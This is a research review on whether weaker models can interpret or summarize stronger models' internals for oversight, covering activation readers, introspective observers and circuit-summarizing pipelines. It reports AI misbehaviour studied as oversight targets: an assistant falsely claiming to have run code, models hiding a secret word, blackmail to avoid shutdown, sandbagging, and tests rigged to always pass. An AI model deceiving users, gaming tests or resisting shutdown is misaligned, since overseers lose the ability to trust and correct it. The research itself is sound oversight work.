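The biggest improvement came from increasing the reader from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and gains beyond that were modest. The results table shows the 8B reader ahead of the 4B one on most measures of its answers, although the researchers write that it did worse on all of them. Size mattered little for questions about broad categories, such as the tone of a text, and more for questions about specific facts. Only the two smallest readers had fewer parameters than the target, Llama-3.1-8B, and parameter count is a rough guide to ability. Qwen3-4B is newer than the target and may not be weaker in any way that matters here.

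The size of the target mattered even less. With Qwen3-4B as the reader, the BERTScore was 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.369 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B. The largest target, more than eight times the size of the reader, had the highest score. If the difference in size alone made large targets hard for small readers, larger targets should have scored lower.

In the comparison closest to the proposal, the target was Gemma-3-12B. Validation loss was 1.600 when the 12B model read its own activations and 1.659 when the 4B reader read them. On average (geometric mean), the 12B model assigned the correct next token a probability of about 20.2%, and the 4B reader about 19.0%. Training the 4B reader also took fewer GPU-hours per pass through the data, 2.7 instead of 7.1 in the first stage and 11.6 instead of 26.5 in the second. Part of the reduction comes from storing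 the target's activations beforehand, so the target doesn't have to be in memory during training.

Overseers might also want to reuse a reader that they have already examined. Adapter-only transfer tests this by freezing a reader that has learned to answer questions about one target and training only a new adapter for another target. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen3-4B reader that had learned on a different target got a BERTScore of 0.346, against 0.369 with full training. There was no loss in the other direction. This is useful for a trusted model because the part that writes the English stays the same from one target to the next. Each layer of each target still needs its own adapter, so a target with 60 layers would need 60.

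#### How good are the answers?

The gap between self-reading and outside reading is small partly because both are poor. The researchers had two other language models grade 50 answers from each type of task against the original text, apparently from Qwen3-4B reading its own activations. For questions of fact, 64% to 70% of the answers were at least roughly on topic, but only 24% to 30% got the details at least partly right. When the reader had to give the gist of a text, the figures fell to 8% to 16% for topic and 4% to 6% for detail. In one case, the target had read that Syria was pulling some of its security forces out of positions in Lebanon. The reader reported that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinian refugees out, which a reviewer without the original text would have no reason to doubt.

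Some of the reader's score doesn't come from the activation. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, leaving the trained reader with only the question, it still did fairly well on broad categories, though much worse on facts and gist. A reader can learn what answers usually look like, so a reviewer can't tell from a single answer whether it came from the activation or was a guess.

The texts were also short, at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. A target working through a long task carries much more information than that from one token to the next.

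The most serious limit is that the test questions can be answered from the text the target has just read. They cover things like which country a place is in, who won an election, or how a critic felt about a film. Reviewers normally have that text already, and want to know how the target interprets it, what the target is about to do, and why. Recovering the text is a fair test of whether information gets through the adapter, and a reader that fails it is unlikely to manage anything harder. But passing is much easier than detecting a plan the target hasn't yet written down, such as finding at the end of a poem's first line that the target plans to end the second with "rabbit". *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes the method as a readout of what an activation represents, not an explanation of what causes the target's behavior.

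### The advantage of explaining oneself

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between models explaining themselves and models explaining other models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B as the target and trained several explainers to describe its features from their directions alone, without example passages. When an explainer's vectors differed in size from the target's, they added a trainable linear map to convert between the two. A judge scored the descriptions of unseen features by how closely they matched existing labels. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not part of the training, and scored those descriptions with a simulator, as others have done for neuron labels. Both scores below are out of 100.

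| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier release) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a fine-tuned version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer: copy the most similar feature's label | 58.5 | 38.9 |

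The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the target and its close relatives, despite being far more capable than the target. On whole activations, every explainer from outside this group of relatives did worse than simply looking up the most similar feature in the training data (bottom row). Familiarity with the target's representations seems to matter more here than general ability. A weak summarizer's lack of ability may therefore hurt it less than expected, but being unrelated to the target may hurt it more. This comparison included no explainer smaller than the target, so it did not test the two disadvantages together.

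A model also needs more examples to learn to read another model's activations than to read its own. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% and 80% of its final scores on the two measures for unseen features, while Qwen reached 35% and 24% of its own.

Differences in training probably explain most of why these gaps are larger than those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Qwen3-4B was trained on hundreds of thousands of whole activations and then tested on more of the same, whereas the explainers in Li and colleagues' study were trained only on single features before being tested on whole activations. The target handled that change, but the other models mostly didn't. The map between the two models' activations also matters. Training it beforehand to place the target's activations near the 70B model's own raised that model's score from 12.6 to 33.8. A good part of the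 other models' disadvantage therefore comes from how activations are mapped between models, and better adapters may reduce it. But the activations that matter most to a reviewer are likely to be unusual, such as those of a target that is deceiving someone, and there won't be many of those to train another model on.

Li and colleagues also tested explanations that are closer to reasons for a model's output. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as "Hint: A", and trained explainers to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen predicted its own behavior exactly in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's in 58.1%. In a second test, they replaced one of Qwen's activations with one from a different sentence, and the explainers predicted the effect on the output. Qwen was right about itself in 64.0% of cases, and Llama was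 right about Qwen in 54.1%. Before this training, Qwen predicted the effect of the hint in only 8.9% of cases, so privileged access to its own internals is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to describe them.

### A reader inside the target

Transluce, the organization behind the small neuron explainer, later took self-explanation further in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) by adding an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks. The observer, reading the same conversation, reports that the claim is false.

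The researchers trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do with a prompt, and checked its predictions against what the assistant did. They also gave the assistant instructions the observer couldn't see, such as to talk like a pirate, and had the observer explain the resulting behavior. They then tested the observer on new problems, including flattery of the user's opinions, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

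The scores are in AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, AUROC is the chance that a random bad transcript gets a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_bad > s_good) + ½ P(s_bad = s_good)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The observer averaged 0.907 over five evaluations, so given one bad and one good transcript, it would pick out the bad one about nine times in ten. Two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 0.684 and 0.647, or about two times in three.

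This is evidence that shared weights help, but not much evidence about weak readers, because the outside models were larger than the target and read transcripts, not activations. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Another outside model, more capable than Qwen and with none of this training, scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts. Either the two trained outsiders were already poor monitors, or training on facts about another model made them worse. The observer's advantage over the best outsider was therefore 0.079, and it disappeared when the monitors reasoned before answering (0.823 for the observer, 0.822 for an outside model). Some of the tests were also small, with only 40 transcripts for cheating on code.

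Even an activation oracle built on Qwen, the target model, scored 0.796 in the same tests, below the outside model that read only the transcript. The oracle sees little of the context, so its lower score doesn't show that activations add nothing. But a weak model that reads activations would have to beat transcript reading, which takes fairly few resources, and overseers who already monitor transcripts would want to know what it catches that they would otherwise miss.

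The observer may not be reading its own internals in any strong sense either. The researchers point out that it trained only on visible behavior, so it might just have learned a good model of how the assistant acts.

### Do models end up with similar representations?

A common reason for optimism about using weaker models to read stronger ones is that language models might learn similar representations. They train on much of the same text with the same goal of predicting it, and there may be only a limited number of good ways to represent what the text is about. If two models arrange concepts in roughly the same way, the weaker model needs only a simple translation from the stronger model's activations to its own.

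Reading across models works to some extent, but the Universal Activation Verbalizer's results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Its adapter has 241 million parameters and is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, so it could learn to translate between representations that have little in common. The linear map of Li and colleagues is a better test because it can only rotate, stretch and project the activations. With a map trained in advance, the 70B Llama model scored close to the target on single features (74.1 against 76.2) but well below it on whole activations (33.8 against 49.7). The two models are from the same family, which should be a favorable case.

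The main obstacle is getting the smaller model to interpret the larger model's activations, not fitting them into smaller vectors. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 2,560 loses at least 1,536 independent directions, but an adapter that spreads the activation over eight vectors of 2,560 has 20,480 numbers to work with and doesn't have to lose any.

Convergence can make the proposal work only if the target's extra ability comes mostly from doing more with concepts that the weaker model shares. If the target represents some property of proteins that the small model never learned, the adapter has nothing in the small model to map it to, and the description will probably be as vague as a weak explainer's label. Convergence might even be weakest between strong and weak models, the case that matters here, because if models grow more alike as they get better, two strong models should resemble each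 other more than either resembles a weak one.

The adapter would also have to work on text unlike its training data. Nobody can train it on labelled examples of a frontier model's secret plans, so overseers would have to assume that an adapter trained on encyclopedia entries and news stories also works on those plans. The whole-activation scores of Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because outside readers' scores fell much more than the target's when the material changed.

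### An earlier version of the target as the reader

The table of explainers suggests a way around the translation problem. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as the target itself did, and scored within half a point of it on whole activations. Overseers could therefore build the reader from an older version of the target, or from the base model before it was trained to be an assistant. The reader's activations would have the same vector sizes as the target's and much the same directions. But the reader would not be weak, so overseers could trust it only on the grounds that it predates the training they are worried about, and that may not be enough.

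Anthropic already does something similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the autoencoders for their frontier models from early snapshots of those models. They report that the trained autoencoders seem to transfer well to the pretrained model and to other versions, though they did not study this carefully.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the published autoencoders for four open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on fine-tuned versions of those models without retraining the autoencoders. Most of the fine-tuned versions were model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. The main set included 20 for each original model, and each had learned to conceal a secret word. When the fine-tuning was light, the reconstructor could rebuild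 the activations from the descriptions nearly as well as it did for the original models, except in the largest model, where quality fell noticeably.

Having both versions also lets overseers look at what has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt through the original model and the fine-tuned one, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the verbalizer the difference:

Δ = h_new − h_old

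It wasn't obvious that this would produce anything sensible, because the verbalizer had trained only on whole activations. The researchers therefore first tried it on word analogies like "king − man + woman". At the most informative position, the description named the right fourth word (here, "queen") between 80% and 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. With the model organisms, the differences revealed the secret word in most cases. The most revealing tokens came before the user's prompt, so the reader could find what the fine-tuning was about before the model received a question or wrote anything. This is attractive for an auditor because a model that hasn't yet seen the prompt has little evidence about whether it is being tested.

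The results were weaker for models that had picked up broadly harmful behavior from narrow training, such as training on bad medical advice. On these models, the autoencoders beat a method that looked only at outputs, but not the best existing methods for comparing models. A secret word is also unusually easy to find. It is a single familiar concept that was strongly trained into the model, and it is clear whether a reader has named it.

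Whether a reader still works on a later version of the target depends on how much the target has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measure this with the activation shift, the average squared difference between the two versions' activations on the same prompt, divided by the normal spread between activations on different prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the activations, and a shift of 1 means that it moved them about as far as a change of prompt would. Overseers could track the shift and the fraction of variance explained during training, and retrain the reader when it starts to get worse. They can compute both numbers without knowing what the activations mean. But both are averages over the prompts that overseers use, so a change that appears only in rare situations could barely affect them.

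These results may not extend to frontier models, because the fine-tuning in these experiments was mostly light and a frontier model goes through far more training between its base version and its release. The drop in the 70B model adds to this concern, although one large model isn't enough to establish a trend. The approach also fails whenever a laboratory trains a new model from scratch. The previous generation would be the natural choice for a weaker and better understood reader, but its vector sizes and directions differ from the new model's, so it needs an adapter.

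## Can a smaller model condense a circuit into an account a person can check?

A reviewer who knows what a model represents at one moment may still not know why it produced its output. The reviewer needs a circuit to explain that, and circuits are harder to summarize because the links between topics matter as much as the topics. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized that Austin goes with Dallas, with "Texas" active only as an association. A list of topics (Dallas, Texas, capital, Austin) fits both explanations. A useful summary has to show which topics led to which others, how strongly, and in what combinations, since "Texas" leads to "Austin" only in combination with "capital". Barez similarly criticizes systems that explain a prediction with a flat list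 of concepts, and plans to use graphs of concepts instead.

Researchers usually start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the circuit behind one output. Its nodes are input tokens, features or neurons, and possible next tokens. Its arrows show estimates of how strongly one node influenced another. To turn the graph into an account, someone has to prune the weak nodes, group similar features, name the groups, describe the paths between them, and test the account by changing the target model's activations. Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours (Patel, Zhang and Hu, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026).

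### Three summaries of one graph

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which the model ignored a tool's output. A user asked it to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. An auditor would want to know whether it was deceiving the user or just relying on its own arithmetic.

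The attribution graph suggests that the model relied on its own arithmetic. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. Here are three summaries a model could write of this graph, with the links each one needs.

| Summary | Links it needs | Does the graph have them? |
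|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "The model worked out a number ending in 91 before it called the tool. Its answer drew on that number and on the tool's 492, but more on its own." | From the problem to "ends in 91", before the tool call; from "ends in 91" to the answer, stronger than the link from "ends in 92" | Yes |
| Vague: "The model combined its own arithmetic with the tool's result." | From each number to the answer, at any strength | Yes, but it would also have them if the tool's number had won |
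| Wrong about motive: "The model saw that the tool disagreed and answered 491 to hide this from the user." | From the tool's result, through some feature for concealment, to the answer 491 | The researchers describe no such path |

A reviewer who checked the vague summary against the graph would find support for every word. But the summary omits the relative strengths, so it would fit equally well if the model had answered 492. The summary that is wrong about motive has the right numbers but adds a path that isn't in the graph.

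The team's natural language autoencoder mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A summarizer given the same descriptions without their positions could easily put "491", "492" and "deception" together in the wrong order.

The summaries also lead to different predictions. Based on the accurate summary, turning down the "ends in 91" features should move the answer towards 492. If the model was concealing something, turning down whatever features represent concealment should change what it reports. The vague summary makes no testable prediction.

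### What ordinary code can do

Pruning needs no language model. A program can score each neuron by how much it contributed to the output:

score = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation)

If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit of activation adds 0.3 to the target's score for "Austin", the program gives the neuron a value of 0.6. It then ranks the neurons by this value and drops those below a cut-off.

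Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few neurons such a ranking needs to keep. Their target, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose verbs that agree with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, using the difference in activation between the two sentences of a pair, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. One of their two measures was faithfulness:

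faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the target's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit held at its average activation, and ∅ is the model with every neuron held at its average. If the preference is 6 for M, 1 for ∅ and 5.5 for C, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.9. The other measure, completeness, is calculated the same way but with only the circuit's neurons held at their averages. It should be near 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to produce the preference without the circuit.

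About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. A summarizer can read 200 descriptions much more easily than a million. Using neurons also means overseers don't have to train a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations imperfectly. But verb agreement is one of the simplest language tasks, and a decision to mislead a user could easily involve far more neurons.

Another limitation is that, to keep the calculation simple, the method treats the target's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, as fixed. A graph of the 491 case built this way would show how much each number contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended more to 491. A motive to conceal could be the reason, and even a perfect summary of the graph would miss it.

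Code can do the grouping too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, an automated pipeline from several of the same researchers, give each neuron two profiles. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron pushed each candidate for the next token up or down. The program compares two neurons on both profiles and combines the similarities with a harmonic mean:

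s = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of the neurons' inputs and b is the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 get a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions therefore rarely end up in the same group. When the program made 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

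Using this code doesn't require trusting a language model's motives, and anyone with the target's weights can rerun it. But the code can still leave out something important. In one of 100 graphs, Patel and colleagues found that pruning had removed every feature for the step they were looking for. People also choose the cut-off, the prompts and the number of groups. ADAG uses 20, 64 or 256 groups, set by hand depending on the task. And if overseers let the target write the code, they have to trust the target again.

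### Grouping and naming with a language model

Naming the groups takes judgment about meaning, so both teams use language models for it. Patel and colleagues also use a model to form the groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to summarize circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages and from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges or drops groups. Patel and colleagues instruct it not to merge features that represent Texas with features that make Gemma output "Texas". Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

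The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. It missed the group in two others, and the last was the pruning failure. Switching off the groups it found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

They also compared GPT-5 mini's groups with people's on 15 graphs. A judge model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with people's groups, 81% with groups that GPT-5 mini made from the top 50 features, and 22% with random groups. The comparison favors GPT-5 mini because it had formed its groups from feature descriptions like the ones in the test. GPT-5 mini also wrote the descriptions of people's groups, so the test doesn't measure how well people name them. The score for GPT-5 mini's groups rose to 93% with all features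 included, probably in part because the wrong options came from features it had already set aside as irrelevant.

A high score on this test doesn't show that the groups explain anything. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Earlier research had found that language models add along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to any step of the calculation. Most named digits in the problem or were as vague as "digit tokens". Yet groups from 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the same picking test. A summarizer that labeled both "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" as "digit tokens" would lose the difference that the accurate summary of the rigged tool depends on.

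The cause is more likely the information the summarizer received than its ability, since GPT-5 mini is far more capable than Gemma-2-2B. The pipeline leaves out each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the links between features. ADAG instead gave its language models the input and output profiles, computed over all 10,000 two-digit additions, and they produced names like "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". The targets and summarizers differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a weak summarizer with good measurements might do better than a strong one with only example passages. Patel and colleagues also mention a method by Birardi and Paulo that groups features by how they respond to related prompts written by a language model.

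ADAG uses three models to describe groups in Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce's 8-billion-parameter explainer describes what activates each group, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes what the group does to the output, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses both descriptions into a few words. Arora and colleagues compared the explainer's and Haiku's descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups from the Dallas circuit. They scored each description by how well a simulator could use it to predict the real profiles. The explainer's input descriptions scored about as well as the expert's, with an average correlation of 0.774 against 0.779, and Haiku's output descriptions scored higher than the expert's, at 0.812 against 0.648. The models had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

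The small explainer's result is the closest thing here to evidence that a modest model can summarize a circuit, but its descriptions can be strange. One starts with the word "mustacheardownloader" and then describes city names. Opus labelled that group "North Carolina", evidently with the help of Haiku's clearer description. Even Opus was inconsistent, calling what appears to be one group "western state capitals" in one place in the published results and "Montana capitals" in another.

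### Testing the names by intervention

Some of ADAG's names held up very well when the researchers changed the groups' activations. The target normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% for the Dallas question. Switching off the group "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the target answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. It had apparently identified the state but not gone on to its capital, which is good evidence that it answers the question in two steps.

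The researchers also examined a prompt that gets harmful medical advice from Llama. The user is in a hurry, has five pills left and can't remember which to take next, and Llama sometimes says to take all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of responses normally and in 88% when the researchers switched off the group named "pills safety redirect", as the name would suggest. But doubling another group, named "safety refusal trigger", raised harmful advice to 66%, the opposite of what a reviewer relying on the name would expect. Doubling the group also made more of the responses incoherent, so the test is imperfect, but it casts doubt on a name written by Opus, the strongest model in the pipeline.

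The evidence from addition is harder to interpret. For 18 + 24, the researchers switched off or doubled each group in turn, and the top answer was always 42. Switching off "sums near 42" left that answer at 93.8%, about the same as after changes to most other groups. Either the group matters less than its name implies, or several groups do the same job and the rest made up for the missing one. Researchers would have to change several groups at once to find out, and a summary that described each group separately would give them little idea of which ones to change together.

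These tests are worth the effort because a description can match the measurements without depending on what it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activations of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when they overwrote an activation, the report often didn't change to match. The models had learned to use other signals that usually accompany the activation.

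### How strong the summarizers have been

| Target | Who groups | Who writes the names | Summarizer compared with the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (Patel and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | Size undisclosed, far more capable | Intermediate step found in 97 of 100 prompts; 12 of 1,885 names for addition refer to a step |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | Code | An 8B explainer, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | One the same size, two more capable | "Austin" falls from 96.5% to 52.7% without "Dallas Texas" |
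| Qwen3-32B (Arora and colleagues) | Code | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Sizes undisclosed, probably more capable | "Austin" falls to 2.6% without "Austin Dallas capital" |

No published experiment seems to vary the summarizer's strength on circuits. Patel and colleagues tried three models as judges and got broadly the same ranking of groupings from each, but they used only GPT-5 mini to annotate. Results on the larger Qwen3-32B are somewhat encouraging for larger targets. Arora and colleagues found its circuit for the Dallas question cleaner than Llama's, although it has more neurons. Cleaner circuits would help a weak summarizer, if the pattern also holds for harder tasks.

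Both systems also name groups without explaining how they lead to the answer, so a reviewer still has to work that out from the arrows. Code could do part of this work by listing the strongest paths in order, with their strengths, leaving the language model to supply the names. In the 491 case, the list would show that "ends in 91" arises before the tool call and has a stronger link to the answer than "ends in 92" does. The summarizer could then not reverse an arrow or invent a path, and if it named a group "concealment", the reviewer could read the passages behind that name. Each call to the model would also be small, since GPT-5 mini handled even the 585-feature graphs in batches of 50 descriptions.

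A strong path is not always an important one, so someone still has to choose which graphs to review. Patel and colleagues tried automating that choice too. They annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Annotating them by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers looked at ten graphs and found two interesting. In one, the prompt was about a highway that begins to follow "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The target model's next word was "Fork", and when the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the experiment can't show how many interesting ones GPT-5.4 missed, or how many more a weaker model would have missed.

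## What is lost when the summarizer is weaker than the model it describes?

Suppose a target model has learned to write software tests that always pass because each test compares a value with itself. A reviewer would want to know this, but the summary could omit it for any of four reasons. The sparse autoencoder may have no feature for such tests. It may have one, but the summary may have no room to mention it. The summarizer may process the passages that activate the feature, miss the flaw in the tests, and describe the feature only as "unit tests". Or the summarizer may detect the flaw, attribute it to careless coding, and leave it out.

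Only the last two losses depend on the capability gap, because a stronger summarizer would still work from the same dictionary of features and under the same word limit. Before overseers blame a bad summary on a weak summarizer, they need some idea of how much any summarizer would have lost.

### A limit on every summary

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to strong and weak summarizers alike. Let Y be a fact that matters for safety, F the internals that the tools have extracted, and S a summary made from F alone. Then:

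I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;F)

I(Y;S) is the mutual information between the fact and the summary, which measures how much reading S reduces someone's uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading, and H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Rewriting the internals can lose information about the fact but can't add any.

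For example, suppose a reviewer thinks the target is equally likely to sandbag or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the extracted features point to the right answer 90% of the time, they carry about 0.53 bits. A summarizer that misreports the features' answer 10% of the time produces a summary that is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A weaker summarizer that misreports it 30% of the time produces a summary that is right 66% of the time and carries only 0.08 bits, so most of the information in the features is lost. Even a perfect summarizer could convey no more than the 0.53 bits in the features.

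This limit applies when the summarizer works from F alone. If it also reads a transcript T of what the target did, the limit becomes I(Y;F,T), which may be higher. When the features contain little information about the question, overseers would gain more from giving the summarizer better inputs than from choosing a stronger summarizer.

The inequality also concerns only the amount of information, not whether anyone can use it. Ten million features may contain nearly everything a reviewer wants to know, but the reviewer learns nothing from them if they go unread, so a summary that contains far less can be far more useful.

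### What the dictionary never captured

Board games are useful for measuring what a dictionary misses because researchers know the true state of the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained on transcripts of chess games. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each read one named property from the activations, such as which piece is on a square. The probes scored 0.98 out of 1, so the model was clearly tracking the board. The best dictionaries scored only 0.48 when single features were used to identify the same properties. When the researchers combined features to rebuild the board, the score rose to 0.85.

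A summarizer that labels features one at a time is closer to the 0.48 case. Probes would do better, but someone has to specify the property to probe for first, so they don't help with a flaw nobody has thought of.

Rare features may be the worst affected. In another experiment in the survey, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size to recover them. As in real text, some directions were active much more often than others. Two common types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The best type found 43%. These percentages may not carry over to real models, because the directions were random and unrelated to one another, unlike a real model's concepts. But a dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well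 and still miss most of the directions that produced them. This matters because a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances is likely to involve rare features.

A larger dictionary helps up to a point. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that reconstruction error falls with dictionary size n roughly as a power law plus a constant:

error ≈ c + a·n⁻ᵇ

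As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but c remains. Some of the error comes from features that the dictionary hasn't learned but a larger one could. Another part, known as nonlinear error, is harder to learn and seems to contain fewer of these unlearned features. It still affects the target's predictions in proportion to its size, so overseers can't dismiss it as noise. The study is two years old and used autoencoders for Gemma 9B, so newer methods may leave less error.

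Overseers can avoid the dictionary and its omissions by working with neurons or whole activations, but these methods can also lose information. Natural language autoencoders, for example, left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained in Anthropic's models.

### What fits into a short text

A summary's limited length is less of a problem if the summarizer knows what to include. The reference numbers of 50 features out of 10 million would fit in one paragraph, but a description of every feature active during a long transcript would not fit in a book. A short text therefore has room for the answer to almost any one question but not to all of them, so a summary written before anyone has asked a question must leave out nearly everything.

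A separate difficulty is whether a model's internals can be put into words at all. The most direct evidence is a July 2026 study from Anthropic by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, they measured how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the activations at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J for each layer. The list of words then comes from the scores:

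scores = W · norm(J·h)

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. No one has to train another model, and reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, and at least 90% of the variance was always outside the J-space.

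Reviewers might still learn more than a tenth of what matters, because the J-space can influence a model's reports more than its share of the variance suggests. In one test, the researchers had the model think of, say, a sport and then name it. They took the model's representation of a different sport and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, which held about 93%. Swapping in the J-space part put the new sport among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the remainder did so in 5%.

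The J-space also contained some of what an auditor would most want to know. In a staged scenario, the model read emails about an executive who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" appeared in the readout, along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the words about the scenario being artificial, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs, so the model's recognition of the test had evidently been one reason for its good behaviour.

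Other computations don't use the J-space. The researchers asked the model to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this kind of processing to the way the brain adjusts posture.

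A plan that a model has to think through would probably show up in the J-lens, but a bad habit that training has made automatic might not. Any summarizer that relied on the readout would then miss the habit, however capable it was. A summarizer that used feature labels might not miss it, because an outsider may still find it easy to describe what the target can't say about itself, with a label such as "keeps track of line length". Gurnee and colleagues found that most autoencoder features lie outside the J-space, and that these mainly concern grammar and bookkeeping, which people have words for.

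The J-lens is also limited to single tokens, so a prompt injection (an attack hidden in text that the model reads) appears as "prompt" and "injection" somewhere in a list. The list doesn't show how its words are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Shi and colleagues add that they know of no replication and that outsiders can't examine the models used in the experiments.

### Failing to recognize a fact, and failing to see that it matters

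A label such as "unit tests" may be true but too vague to record that the tests always pass, and anything that relies on the label will then lack that fact. A reviewer who searched all 10 million labels for tests that always pass would find nothing, and would have no reason to suspect the "unit tests" label.

The target model's own vocabulary may sometimes help a weak summarizer. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw sequence of a protein, the J-lens readout named the protein's biological function. A weak summarizer that saw only the sequence would probably have written "protein sequences". With the readout, it could copy the more specific term but couldn't check whether it was correct.

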